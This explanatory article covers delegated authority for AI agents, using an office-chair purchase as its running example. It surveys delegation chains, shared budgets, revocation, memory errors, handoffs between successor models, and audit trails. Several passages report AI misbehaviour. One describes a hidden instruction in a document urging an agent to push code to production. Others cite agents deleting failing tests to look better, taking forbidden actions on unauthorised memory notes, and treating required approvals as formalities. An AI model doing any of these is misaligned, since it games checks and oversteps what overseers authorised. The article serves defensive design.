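| Action | Able | Allowed | Obliged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order chairs on 9 June, before the manager approves | Yes | No | No |
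| Ask B for a second quote on 4 June | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer A on 12 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer A on 12 June while the mail server is down | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer A after the manager has forbidden all contact with suppliers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order lamps on 2 July with what is left of the budget | Yes | No | No |

If the manager forbids contact, the agent should point out that the promise to A still stands.

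A harness always records what the agent can do, because it gives the model a list of tools. That list is easily mistaken for a record of what the agent is permitted to do. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity, Bucci and Lu point out that people often hold back from things they could do because of rules, professional norms and the prospect of answering for them. Software without explicit checks acts up to the limit of its abilities.

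One remedy is to reduce the agent's abilities until they nearly match its permissions. South and colleagues describe a user who puts a credit card number in an agent's prompt and tells it to keep to a budget. The budget then holds only if the model follows the instruction. If the booking service stores the card and enforces a spending limit, the agent can't overspend there even if it ignores the instruction.

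### Following a request through a chain

When a sub-agent asks for a document, the system has to establish whose permission it is using. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) approaches this through contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee entitled to the performance. Delegating a debt raises the question of who stays liable to the obligee. The paper deals with access, so it focuses on whether an unbroken chain connects the agent to a person with the right to grant that access.

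Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, store authority as links between people, agents and resources. A link can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent run inside the company's network. A policy can also cap the number of further delegations or require several people to approve one. In their example, a developer called Alice uses a team of coding agents:

1. Alice has the right to view a project's folder, which contains a design document.
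2. She delegates to an agent called Planner until the end of the day.
3. Planner opens a session within the web development department, which is the area the folder belongs to.
4. Planner delegates document reading to another agent, DocReader, which has an active session in the same area.
5. DocReader asks to open the design document.

The software grants this request because a valid chain of delegation runs from DocReader through Planner to Alice, who may view the document herself, and because DocReader has an active session in the right area. If Alice's delegation expires or DocReader's session ends, the same request fails, and nobody has to find and delete DocReader's permission separately.

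Suppose the design document contains a hidden instruction to push the project's code to production. The instruction may influence what DocReader writes, but the software refuses the push because DocReader's delegation covers only reading. If the task needs repository access, Planner can delegate it to a coding agent called Copilot, and the software then checks Copilot's delegation chain separately. This protection works only if the software checks every request.

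Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules let an agent use a permission only if a person holds it, a valid delegation chain links that person to the agent, and there is an active session in a suitable area. The proof doesn't show that each link narrowed what the next agent could do. In their basic rules, a delegation link applies to every permission the person holds. If Alice is also allowed to edit the folder, restricting DocReader to reading requires an extra condition or a separate area, which Ibrahim and Li leave to the policy designer.

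### Narrowing at each step

A sub-agent's scope must stay within its parent's because the parent can't give away authority it doesn't have. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could get around its 20,000-euro limit by starting a sub-agent with a 50,000-euro limit. The same applies to time limits and conditions. If the sub-agent's permission to buy ran until 31 July, or left out the approval rule, the purchasing agent could do through the sub-agent what it may not do itself.

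Proposals differ on how much of its authority an agent should be able to pass to a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, requires an agent to pass on only the part that the subtask needs, and never the whole. This limits the damage if an attacker takes over the sub-agent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, written mainly by Debbi Bucci, allows an agent to pass on all of its authority, but no more. It also warns against banning further delegation altogether, because agents that can't delegate part of their authority may share their credentials instead, which hands over all of it.

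The two positions are compatible if software enforces the rule that delegators pass on no more authority than they hold, and delegators aim to pass on as little as possible in each grant. Software can easily check that 15,000 is less than 20,000, but deciding that a sub-agent needs only the right to request quotes takes some understanding of the task.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest meta-permissions, which determine what permissions an agent may give to others. An agent that is competent to buy chairs isn't necessarily a good judge of which other agents to trust with money, so it might have to ask an outside verifier before it delegates. They would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For risky work, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. Their framework, which also covers bidding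 for tasks and agents' reputations, is a proposal that they have not tested as a working system.

### Two limits of 15,000 euros

Giving each sub-agent a lower spending limit than the agent's own doesn't keep the total within budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 20,000 euros lets one sub-agent spend up to 15,000 on chairs and another up to 15,000 on desks. If the chairs cost 12,000 euros and the desks 11,000, both sub-agents stay within their limits but spend 23,000 in total, and they could spend as much as 30,000.

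With a budget B and sub-agents with limits l₁ to lₙ, narrowing guarantees only that each limit is at most B. Staying within budget requires that the amounts they actually spend, x₁ to xₙ, satisfy

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B

The simplest way to ensure this is to choose limits that add up to no more than B, such as 10,000 euros each. The sub-agents then don't need to coordinate, but the chairs sub-agent can't place its 12,000-euro order even if the desks turn out to cost only 7,000 and the two orders would total 19,000.

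A shared ledger like the one for the two branches avoids this waste. When the chairs sub-agent places a hold of 12,000 euros, 8,000 remain, so the ledger rejects a hold for the 11,000-euro desks but would accept one for the 7,000-euro desks. But whichever sub-agent asks first can leave the other without enough money. If the company can't do without desks, the purchasing agent should reserve funds for them at the start.

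The ledger must also count each order against every grant above it in the chain. If the chairs sub-agent starts two sub-agents of its own and each spends 9,000 euros, the total of 18,000 is within the manager's budget but exceeds the 15,000 for chairs. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions so it can refuse prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time, and the ledger must do the same.

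Two permissions can together allow something that should be forbidden. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a person who may draft a payment instruction and may approve payments, but whose institution forbids the same person to do both for one payment. In the office purchase, an agent that may read A's confidential discount and may write to B could reveal the discount to B, which neither permission was meant to allow.

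### Chains and envelopes

Armesto and Kolb offer a different way to record authority, the delegation envelope. It is the set of actions an agent may take without asking, and an action a belongs to it only if it meets four conditions:

D(K) = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

K is the written agreement that sets the conditions. The action must fit the task (σ) and rest on acceptable evidence (ε), the agent must be using a permitted method (π), and the institution's rules must authorise the action (ι). The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the edge, and must refer the matter to somebody else or refrain if it is outside.

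The running example is an agent that rebooks a business trip. It must use fares less than 15 minutes old and may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by at most 200 dollars (or 200 of another unit the company sets). It may put a fare on hold and draft a message to the traveller, but it needs approval for an international flight or a fare increase above the cap.

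For an order with supplier B on 12 June, the four conditions might be that the order is for the chairs the company wants, B confirmed the price that day, the ledger holds the money, and the manager approved the order. Ibrahim and Li's chain covers only the last of these well. It could show that the agent's authority goes back to the manager, but unless somebody had added a condition about the price, the chain would be just as valid for an order at B's expired price of 18,400 euros as for one at the new price.

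Armesto and Kolb also provide for the shared budget by adding a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which can cover order, accumulated risk and the separation of duties. Ibrahim and Li's rules determine whether a given agent may use a given resource, but Ibrahim and Li don't claim that the rules can count in general. The harness would have to keep the running total elsewhere and supply the result as a condition.

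The envelope's breadth makes it harder to enforce. Some conditions depend on a model's judgement, for example whether a chair matches what the manager described. Armesto and Kolb therefore allow a version in which the agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate, and Armesto and Kolb present no experiment that tests this.

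Ibrahim and Li measured how long their permission checks took, using artificial records modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 links. Adding agents and delegations made the average check up to 2.2 times slower, but the median stayed under 7 milliseconds. This is fast enough to check every request, though the test did not measure whether people will set up the links correctly.

The two approaches work reasonably well together. The company can use the chain to check whether the agent's authority comes from someone who has it, and the envelope to check whether this action meets the terms. Neither replaces South and colleagues' tokens for dealings with B, because Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that all the agents can reach and trust.

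### Authority that ends before the agent uses it

A grant can become invalid after the manager issues it but before the agent relies on it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation draft treats this as the central weakness of delegated authority. Many systems check permission only when a session begins, which was less risky when a person was present throughout. The draft proposes checking authority at the time of each action.

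An expiry date helps, but a grant can still outlast its purpose. Suppose the chairs arrive on 20 June and cost 19,600 euros. The grant still has ten days and 400 euros left, so an agent that checks only the date and the balance could use it to buy lamps. The draft uses the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. The manager can prevent this by making the grant end on 30 June or when the chairs arrive, whichever comes first.

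Revocation has to reach everyone who holds authority through the revoked grant. In Ibrahim and Li's system, removing one link breaks every chain that passes through it. But some agents serve more than one principal. If the quotes sub-agent also works for another department, revoking the purchasing agent's grant shouldn't stop that work. Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent chain remains valid.

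Even immediate revocation can come too late. If the manager withdraws the budget at the moment the agent sends an order, whether the order goes through depends on which message arrives first. Bucci and Lu consider this race unavoidable and recommend deciding in advance whether actions already under way may finish.

Under both drafts, software that can't check whether a grant is still valid refuses the action by default. This is sensible for placing an order. But if the permission service is down on the evening of 12 June, refusing to send the cancellation to A costs the company 600 euros. The foundation's draft allows exceptions where refusing would cost more than continuing, if someone has designed and justified them beforehand. The manager could make the cancellation such an exception.

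Revocation also assumes that somebody is able to revoke. If the manager falls seriously ill on 11 June, the grant remains valid until 30 June and no software will report a problem. The foundation's draft argues that systems should keep track of whether the person behind a grant can still direct or stop the agent. It distinguishes five states:

| State of the person | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
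| Normal | Follow current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue within the existing instructions |
| Impaired | Do only what the person authorised in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Pass decisions to the person designated to take over |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the designated authority and the person's earlier wishes |

The states matter more for an agent that manages an elderly person's affairs than for one that buys chairs for a company, which can name a deputy. They are also hard to tell apart. The draft proposes inferring them from signs such as responsiveness and unusual behaviour, but leaves open who has the authority to decide. A system that wrongly judged a capable person to be impaired would put their new instructions on hold, possibly including an instruction to stop. It would be safer to treat instructions to stop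 separately and obey them in most cases, even when the person's state is in doubt.

### How a stored note gains authority

All these checks depend on knowing who said what. Many agents have a long-term memory, in which a model stores past conversations as short notes for later sessions. If B writes "your manager has decided to go with us" and the memory stores "the manager has chosen B", the note appears to record a decision that the manager may never have made. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse: the memory keeps the claim but loses the limits on what the agent may do because of it. Even if the claim is true, it is a mistake to treat B's report as the manager's decision.

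Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, uses pairs of histories that differ in the source of one claim. In one history, the user states the claim. In the other, it comes only from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as an outside report, a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. The later task is the same in both, but the action that is right after one history is forbidden after the other. They made 350 pairs by combining 50 customer-service histories with seven kinds of mistaken promotion, such as treating an assistant's suggestion as a user's decision.

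The benchmark has three modules. Module A tests whether a model drops the limits on a claim when it writes the claim to memory. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority it shouldn't have. The exception was Mem0's classic instructions with GPT-5.5, which kept none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so none could gain authority in memory.

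The count of 48 includes every combination that failed at least once, so it measures how widespread the problem is but not how often it occurs. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, 8.2% stayed in memory with their limits intact, and 74.0% were missing from memory. About two-thirds of the claims that the models kept had gained authority. When the researchers required a model to keep the claim, the share that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source and any endorsement lowered it to 9.9%.

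Module B tests what happens when an agent acts on such a note. The researchers supplied the note themselves, in several forms, and averaged the results over the seven models:

| What the model received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
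| The bare claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the bare claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not they were allowed to, because nothing in the note distinguished the two cases. The general warning made them more cautious about everything. Only the label sharply reduced forbidden actions without making permitted ones less frequent. Naming the source in words helped much less, perhaps because the models then had to work out what that source could authorise.

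Module C runs the whole process, from the original history to the final action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and later acted on them, while Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that supported each note. A fixed rule then turned the sender's role into a label. Adding labels reduced forbidden actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, while permitted actions barely changed, from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs held out for the final test, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none.

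The result comes from one selected combination of models and a simple labelling rule, which gave authority to whatever the user said and none to anything from a tool. In the office purchase, the manager's approval arrives through the purchasing portal, which is a tool, while a colleague who chats with the agent may have no say over the budget. A company would have to base its labels on the authority it has granted instead of on the type of message. Labels also can't restore lost notes, which helps explain why the agent completed only 40% of the permitted actions.

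A model may also fail to follow a correct label. In Module B, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the forbidden actions when the bare claim came with a correct label, compared with at most 1.7% for each of the other six models. The label was already in its input, so a model like this needs a separate gate that reads the label.

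## Passing commitments from one agent to its successor

A correct authority label helps only if it reaches the agent that has to act on it. From 10 June, the purchasing agent runs on a different model, which has to keep a promise it didn't make and follow a rule the manager gave its predecessor. Whether it can depends partly on what the company replaces.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay true to a declared identity, divides an agent into parts that can change separately. The identity covers lasting properties and commitments, the memory holds experience that the agent can revise, and the "body" supplies its actions, policies and procedures. A model, a harness and a host computer run all three. The benchmark changes the model and keeps the body fixed, but doesn't follow a working agent through a real migration.

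### Four kinds of succession

| Succession | What continues by default | What somebody must transfer or decide |
|---|---|---|
| New session of the same model | The model's abilities and habits, stored files, and logins kept outside the session | Promises, rules and half-finished steps that were only in the transcript |
| New model version | Stored files, the harness and usually the logins | The same items, plus permission for the new model to use the old one's authority |
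| A different agent | Only what the two agents already share, such as a project folder | All of the above, plus tools, logins and the meaning of any private shorthand in the records |
| Several copies of one agent | Everything in the saved state, once per copy | Which copy performs each duty, and how the copies share the budget |

A new session usually disrupts continuity the least. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, in which the harness writes every event to an external log. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The promise to A is then still in storage, but it may not be in the context window, because the harness controls how much of the log the model reads.

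Logins often carry over without anybody deciding that they should. In Anthropic's service, a vault can store logins, and a proxy fetches them using a token tied to the session. This keeps them away from code that the model writes. But because the token is tied to the session, a new model attached to that session would probably have the old one's access. Hawkins (2026) points out in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that a key works just as well for an agent that somebody has silently modified.

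These defaults are the opposite of what the office purchase needs. The new model can probably log in to the purchasing portal immediately, but it may have no record of the promise to A.

### Handoff files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), published on 26 November 2025, describes how to pass coding work between sessions through files. In the first session, an "initializer" agent sets up the project. In each later session, a coding agent makes some progress and leaves the files up to date. The table draws on summaries of the method by ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, JR Academy, a training provider, and Osmani:

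| Artefact or rule | Failure it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| A list of features, often more than 200, with a pass mark for each | A later session sees some progress and declares the whole project finished |
| One feature per session | The agent attempts everything at once and runs out of context with a half-built system |
| Progress notes and version history | A new session rereads the code and guesses what has happened |
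| A startup script and a quick test at the start of each session | The agent builds new features on a broken application |
| Tests of the whole application as a user would see it | The agent marks a feature as complete when only its parts work |
| A ban on removing or editing tests | The agent deletes a failing test to make the results look better |

Anthropic revised this approach in a 2026 post on harness design (covered by InfoQ, April 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit. Compaction didn't solve the problem, so the earlier harness cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the new harness dropped the resets and ran as one continuous session with compaction.

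The revised harness has a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that tests it. At first the generator worked in short sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one case. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints too and had the evaluator check the work at the end. Better models can therefore make some handoffs between sessions unnecessary. The handoff on 10 June is different, because the company is replacing the model itself.

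These files have no field for a creditor, and running the application won't reveal that a supplier expects an email.

Other handoff formats cover more. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a file that records the goal, completed work with evidence, remaining work in order, open decisions with their costs, and rejected approaches. It suggests testing the file by giving it alone to a clean session and checking whether the agent can name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. This test is useful and takes little effort. But a successor also needs the history of a promise, even though the handbook advises that a new session "must not need to know what happened, only what is true". If A disputes what the company promised, for example, the successor needs the email of 1 June.

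*Agent Session Handoff Obligations*, a set of rules for coding agents in the software project gzkit, requires each handoff document to have seven completed sections and a link to the previous handoff. Software rejects a handoff if a section is missing or a file it refers to doesn't exist. A person must check any handoff more than 72 hours old before an agent resumes from it.

An age limit makes sense for prices and code, which change, but a promise still holds when the handoff recording it is old. An agent that had to wait for a person to check an old handoff on 12 June could miss the deadline for answering A. gzkit also limits a chain to 20 linked handoffs, and one handoff per working day would produce 30 in six weeks. Open commitments are therefore better kept in a separate record than copied from one handoff to the next.

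### What successors do with a handoff

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and passed the unfinished code to a successor. The successor received the files alone or with the full event log, a prose summary or structured notes. Adding any of these records reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%. The share of tasks solved changed less, rising from 46% to between 51% and 53% with Qwen as the successor. Structured notes did about as well as prose summaries.

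Structured records did better in Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. The benchmark, called HSC-Bench, includes 739 synthetic tasks in which a successor must respect earlier decisions and completed operations. These are the shares of tasks in which GPT-5.4 met every requirement:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
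| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The summary and the recent transcript were matched in length to the structured state. All six models in the benchmark did better with the full history than with the structured state, so a company that can pass on both probably should. The last row suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out the current state from the history.

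The advantage of structured state over the recent transcript also depends on the scoring. When the score included whether the successor reported an order's status correctly, only GPT-5.4 still did better with structured state. The other five models did worse, though for four the difference was within the margin of error. A correct record also doesn't guarantee the right action. In two of the 114 runs where the structured state recorded that an address had already been updated, the successor updated it again.

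A handoff can also weaken a rule without dropping it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which one agent had correctly identified a missing approval. Later text sometimes still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. In the office purchase, "place no order before the manager approves" could become "manager's approval still to come", and the successor might place the order without waiting.

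The researchers propose that each handoff include four fields: whether the action must stop, what would allow it, who can give permission, and what the agent may do meanwhile. They tested 64 damaged handoffs on two set-ups of the acting agent, and the agent chose the forbidden action in 85% of runs. When they restored all four fields, it never chose that action. When they left out only the stop field, it chose the forbidden action in 7% of runs. Leaving out any one of the other fields caused no forbidden actions.

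The effect was this large partly because the acting agent's basic instructions treated explicit blockers as binding and caveats as non-binding. A prompt to check authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it did not correct the handoff text, so any later agent that receives the same text still gets a weakened rule.

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) deals with obligations that a successor leaves out of its plan. A gate that checks single actions can't catch these omissions. In the paper's example, one model has paid an invoice but hasn't sent the receipt to the right person. Its successor must not pay again, switch to another invoice or declare the task finished.

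The system lists what is fixed and what is still open before the successor proposes anything, and the successor can't change the list. Software then checks that the successor's whole plan covers every open item before allowing the successor to change anything. An item counts as finished only when the system has an execution receipt for it.

Across five test environments, handing over from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5 in this way averaged 70.8% accuracy. Using GPT-5.5 throughout averaged 69.6% and cost about three times as much. In an audit, the system recovered 62 of the 68 obligations that required a lasting change. Fixing the list in advance prevents the successor from dropping an item, but it can't recover an obligation that was left off the list.

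### Succession receipts

A handoff file helps the successor continue the work, but it does little to show supplier A or an auditor that the new agent took over legitimately. *Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed document to show this. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 22 January 2027.

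The issuer is the system that managed and recorded the transfer, and it can issue a receipt only once the transfer is complete. For the replacement on 10 June, the receipt might contain:

| Part | Content on 10 June |
|---|---|
| Parties | The old agent as predecessor and the new one as successor (Sabey calls both "stewards") |
| Revoked authority | The old agent's permission to buy office equipment |
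| Granted authority | The new agent's permission, its scope and the chain of accountability behind it |
| Legitimacy | A reference to the evaluation under which the company approved the transfer |
| Carried obligations and commitments | The answer to A, and the duty to cancel the chairs if the company doesn't buy them |
| Evidence | The issuer's recorded events for these changes, copied exactly |
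| Signature | The issuer's digital signature |

The lists of carried duties have no separate fields for a creditor or deadline, so the successor still needs the full commitment records.

Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the receipt without access to the company's systems. The check relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if anybody alters it. The verifier performs these steps in order:

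1. Recompute the hash of the whole receipt, compare it with the recorded one, and check the signature. The verifier must already have the issuer's key from a source it trusts.
2. Recompute the hash of every embedded event.
3. Check any signatures on the events. The verifier reports a missing signature but rejects the receipt if a signature is wrong.
4. Match the receipt's claims with the events, in both directions.
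5. If the receipt refers to a separate approval of the transfer and the verifier has that approval, check that the two match.

Matching claims and events in both directions prevents unsupported claims and omissions. Every claim needs a supporting event, so the issuer can't state that the new agent may buy office equipment unless an event records that grant. Every inherited duty and revocation in the events must also appear among the claims. Otherwise, the issuer could embed an event in which the new agent inherits the promise to A but leave that promise off the list of claims. Every listed claim would still have a supporting event, but a reader who looked only at the list would miss the promise.

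The check can't find a promise that the issuer never recorded. If the issuer recorded no event for the email of 1 June, the claims and the evidence will still match. The current version of the format also records how far into the issuer's log the evidence reaches. Somebody with a trustworthy copy of the log can use this to look for missing events, but a single receipt can't prove that none are missing.

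A receipt proves only what the issuer recorded. A dishonest issuer can write false events, compute matching hashes and sign everything again. Sabey recommends depositing fingerprints of the log with an outside service, which makes later changes to the history detectable.

Showing A the receipt would also reveal everything else in it, perhaps including the company's budget. *Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) therefore proposes a version that lets the company show different parts to different readers. Another individual draft, *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), covers the case where somebody loses a digital asset with stored state and re-creates it elsewhere. This would be closer to restoring the purchasing agent from a backup.

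### The replacement on 10 June

On the morning of 10 June, the manager hasn't yet chosen a supplier. The agent's records sort as follows:

| Item | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to answer A by 12 June | Passes | The company owes the answer, whichever model it uses |
| Duty to cancel the 40 chairs by 12 June if the company doesn't buy them | Passes | A is still holding the chairs |
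| 600 euros on hold for the cancellation fee | Passes | The company may still have to pay it |
| "Place no order before the manager approves" | Passes | The manager hasn't revoked the rule |
| The plans for A and B, with their evidence | Pass | Both are still open |
| Comparison of delivery times planned for Thursday | Passes as a suggestion | It was only an intention, so the successor may drop it |
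| The old agent's access to email and the portal | Lapses | It no longer does the work |
| The sub-agent's permission to collect quotes | Lapsed on 5 June | The grant had an end date |
| B's price of 18,400 euros | Lapsed on 9 June | The quote has expired |
| Authority to spend up to 20,000 euros | Needs fresh consent, unless the grant covers replacements | The manager gave it to an agent running on another model |

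A doesn't need to consent to any of this, because the company remains the debtor. If another firm took over the purchase and proposed to answer A in the company's place, A would have a stronger reason to object.

The budget is the hardest item to settle. It was granted to "the purchasing agent", which could mean the role or the particular system the manager had come to trust. Treating it as the role is convenient because companies change models often, and managers may stop reading requests for consent if they get them repeatedly. But models differ in relevant ways. In tests by Wei and colleagues, for example, some were much more likely than others to drop a promise when a colleague with no authority told them to.

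Under the *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, the user signs a grant that includes a "model state commitment" along with the scope and time limits. A grant tied to the old model presumably wouldn't cover its replacement without a new signature. For the office purchase, getting fresh consent would be almost no trouble, because the manager already has to approve the order before the agent can place it and can renew the budget in the same message. Until then, the new agent should be allowed to answer A and cancel the chairs, since neither requires it to buy anything.

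The order of the changes matters too. If the company activates the new agent before it revokes the old one's access, both could email A. If it revokes access first, neither agent can act until the new one is activated. A one-hour gap is harmless on 10 June but could cost 600 euros on the evening of 12 June.

Before the new agent acts, the company can ask it to list what it owes, to whom and by when, then compare the list with the commitment records. This would catch any promise the new agent left out while there are still two days to keep it. The harness should still set a reminder for 12 June.

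### Two copies and one promise

Suppose the company instead starts two copies of the agent on 10 June, one to negotiate with each supplier. Both copies begin with the same record, which includes the promise to A. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes such copies, which persist and do their own work, from sub-agents. It warns that an agent can currently create either without any record of the legal authority each one acts under.

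Copying doesn't determine who owes what. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, demonstrate this with a simulation in which the same copied planning skill operates under three sets of rules:

- The copy is a new, independent supplier that has its own duties and receives its own pay.
- The copy is licensed capacity. A temporary executor performs the task and disappears, while the owner of the original receives the payment.
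- The copy is a successor in a "lineage". It inherits the original's standing commitment but not its account balance. All members share one duty for each task, and any member can discharge it for everyone.

All 64 tasks succeeded under each set of rules, with identical routes and completion times. Only the owners, debtors and payments differed. Gurney and Morstatter found no existing institution that matched the lineage as a whole, though their search was limited.

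The lineage seems closest to the office purchase. Both copies can inherit the promise, since A expects only one answer, but they can't both inherit 20,000 euros. However, no task in the simulation failed, so it doesn't show what should happen if neither copy performs the shared duty. The company could assign the duty in several ways:

| Who has the duty | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
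| One copy | A receives one answer | If that copy stops, the other has no duty to step in |
| Both copies, separately | The duty survives if one copy stops | A receives two answers, which may contradict each other |
| Both copies, jointly | One answer is enough | Each copy leaves the job to the other, or both answer at once |
| The company | A's claim survives even if both copies stop | Neither copy answers unless the company assigns the work |

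A copy arguably owes nothing until it makes its own promise. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on Promise Theory, a formal account of cooperation between autonomous agents. The theory's basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." If each copy is a separate agent, the original's promise on 1 June couldn't bind a copy that didn't exist yet.

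The rule may be right about the copies, but it would be unfair to A if it meant nobody owed the answer. A relied on an email from the company, and the company made the copies without asking A. That decision shouldn't weaken A's claim or entitle A to two answers.

Keeping the company as debtor avoids this problem, and the company can assign the work to one copy and keep the other as a backup. For example, the copy that deals with A has until 15:00 on 12 June to send the answer. If the shared record contains no execution receipt by then, the harness transfers the task to the backup and blocks the first copy from sending. The backup checks the sent mail before it answers, in case the first copy has already done so.

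This arrangement depends on a company that outlasts its agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses agents that copy, split and merge so freely that it becomes unclear which of them has acted. It proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. An A-corp could make contracts and hold property in its own name, and an act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the entity's digital certificate. The A-corp's promises would remain its own however many copies it ran. The managing AI could give other AIs limited permissions under the certificate, so it could authorise just one copy to answer A.

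## Tracing who is responsible for an action

An A-corp's certificate would show which legal entity answers for an act, but not which of its agents made a mistake or who approved the act. People call all three "responsible", so an investigator who identifies one can easily believe they have identified the others.

Suppose the manager stays with supplier B, and the 40 chairs arrive on 20 June without the armrests the company asked for. B's quote of 3 June offered chairs with and without armrests at the same price under different product codes, and the sub-agent that collected quotes reported the wrong code. The harness checked the price and expiry date against the quote, but not the code. The purchasing agent copied the code into the order, the manager approved the order, and B delivered what it specified.

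| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the mistake? | The sub-agent, which reported the wrong code | Its report and B's quote |
| Who had the task of ordering? | The purchasing agent | The task record |
| Who authorised the order? | The manager | The approval in the purchasing portal |
| Who must answer for it to B? | The company, which owes B 19,600 euros | The order that B accepted |

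A company that asks only who authorised the order will blame the manager and may not correct the sub-agent, which could then misread the next quote too. If the company asks only what caused the mistake, it may tell B that a software error produced the order. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify leaving B unpaid.

### From the chairs back to the quote

An audit starts from the outside effect, here the chairs in the office, and works backwards. It needs these links:

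| Link | What the record has to contain | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs to order | The order number on B's delivery note, and the execution receipt | Whether the agent ordered the wrong chairs or B sent them |
| Order to approval | The approval's identifier, the text the manager saw, and how many orders used the approval | Whether the manager approved this order or an earlier draft |
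| Order to obligation | The assigned step that the order was meant to complete | Whether the agent was doing its job or acting unasked |
| Order to record | The entries that supplied the price and the code | Which entry was wrong |
| Entry to source | The sub-agent's report and B's quote, as they arrived | Whether B or the sub-agent got the code wrong |

Authorisation software often loses part of this chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing systems typically check only the most recent caller. Their logs might then record the purchasing agent but not the manager it acted for.

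A standard vocabulary for such links has existed since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV describes entities, such as documents, along with the activities that use or produce them and the agents that bear responsibility. Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, lists its relations, which include derivation, use, generation and delegation. The order would look roughly like this:

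- The order *was generated by* the activity of ordering.
- That activity *used* the supplier record.
- The supplier record *was derived from* the sub-agent's report.
- The report *was derived from* B's quote.
- The sub-agent *acted on behalf of* the purchasing agent.
- The purchasing agent *acted on behalf of* the company.

Software can quickly follow these links from the order to the quote. But the "was derived from" link would be the same if the sub-agent had copied the code correctly, so somebody still has to compare the two documents to find the error.

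PROV's delegation relation also doesn't specify how much responsibility each party bears. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". The definition's example, reproduced in LinkML's *Class*, a page from a data-modelling project, is a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way. W3C deliberately put the relation in the past tense because provenance describes what happened, so PROV can't express whether a delegation still holds. To check that, the auditor needs the record of the grant.

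### Finding the step that went wrong

When an agent fails a long task, an investigator may have only a log and a wrong result to start from. Researchers call the search for the cause "failure attribution", and many test methods for it on Who&When, a set of 184 logs from failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

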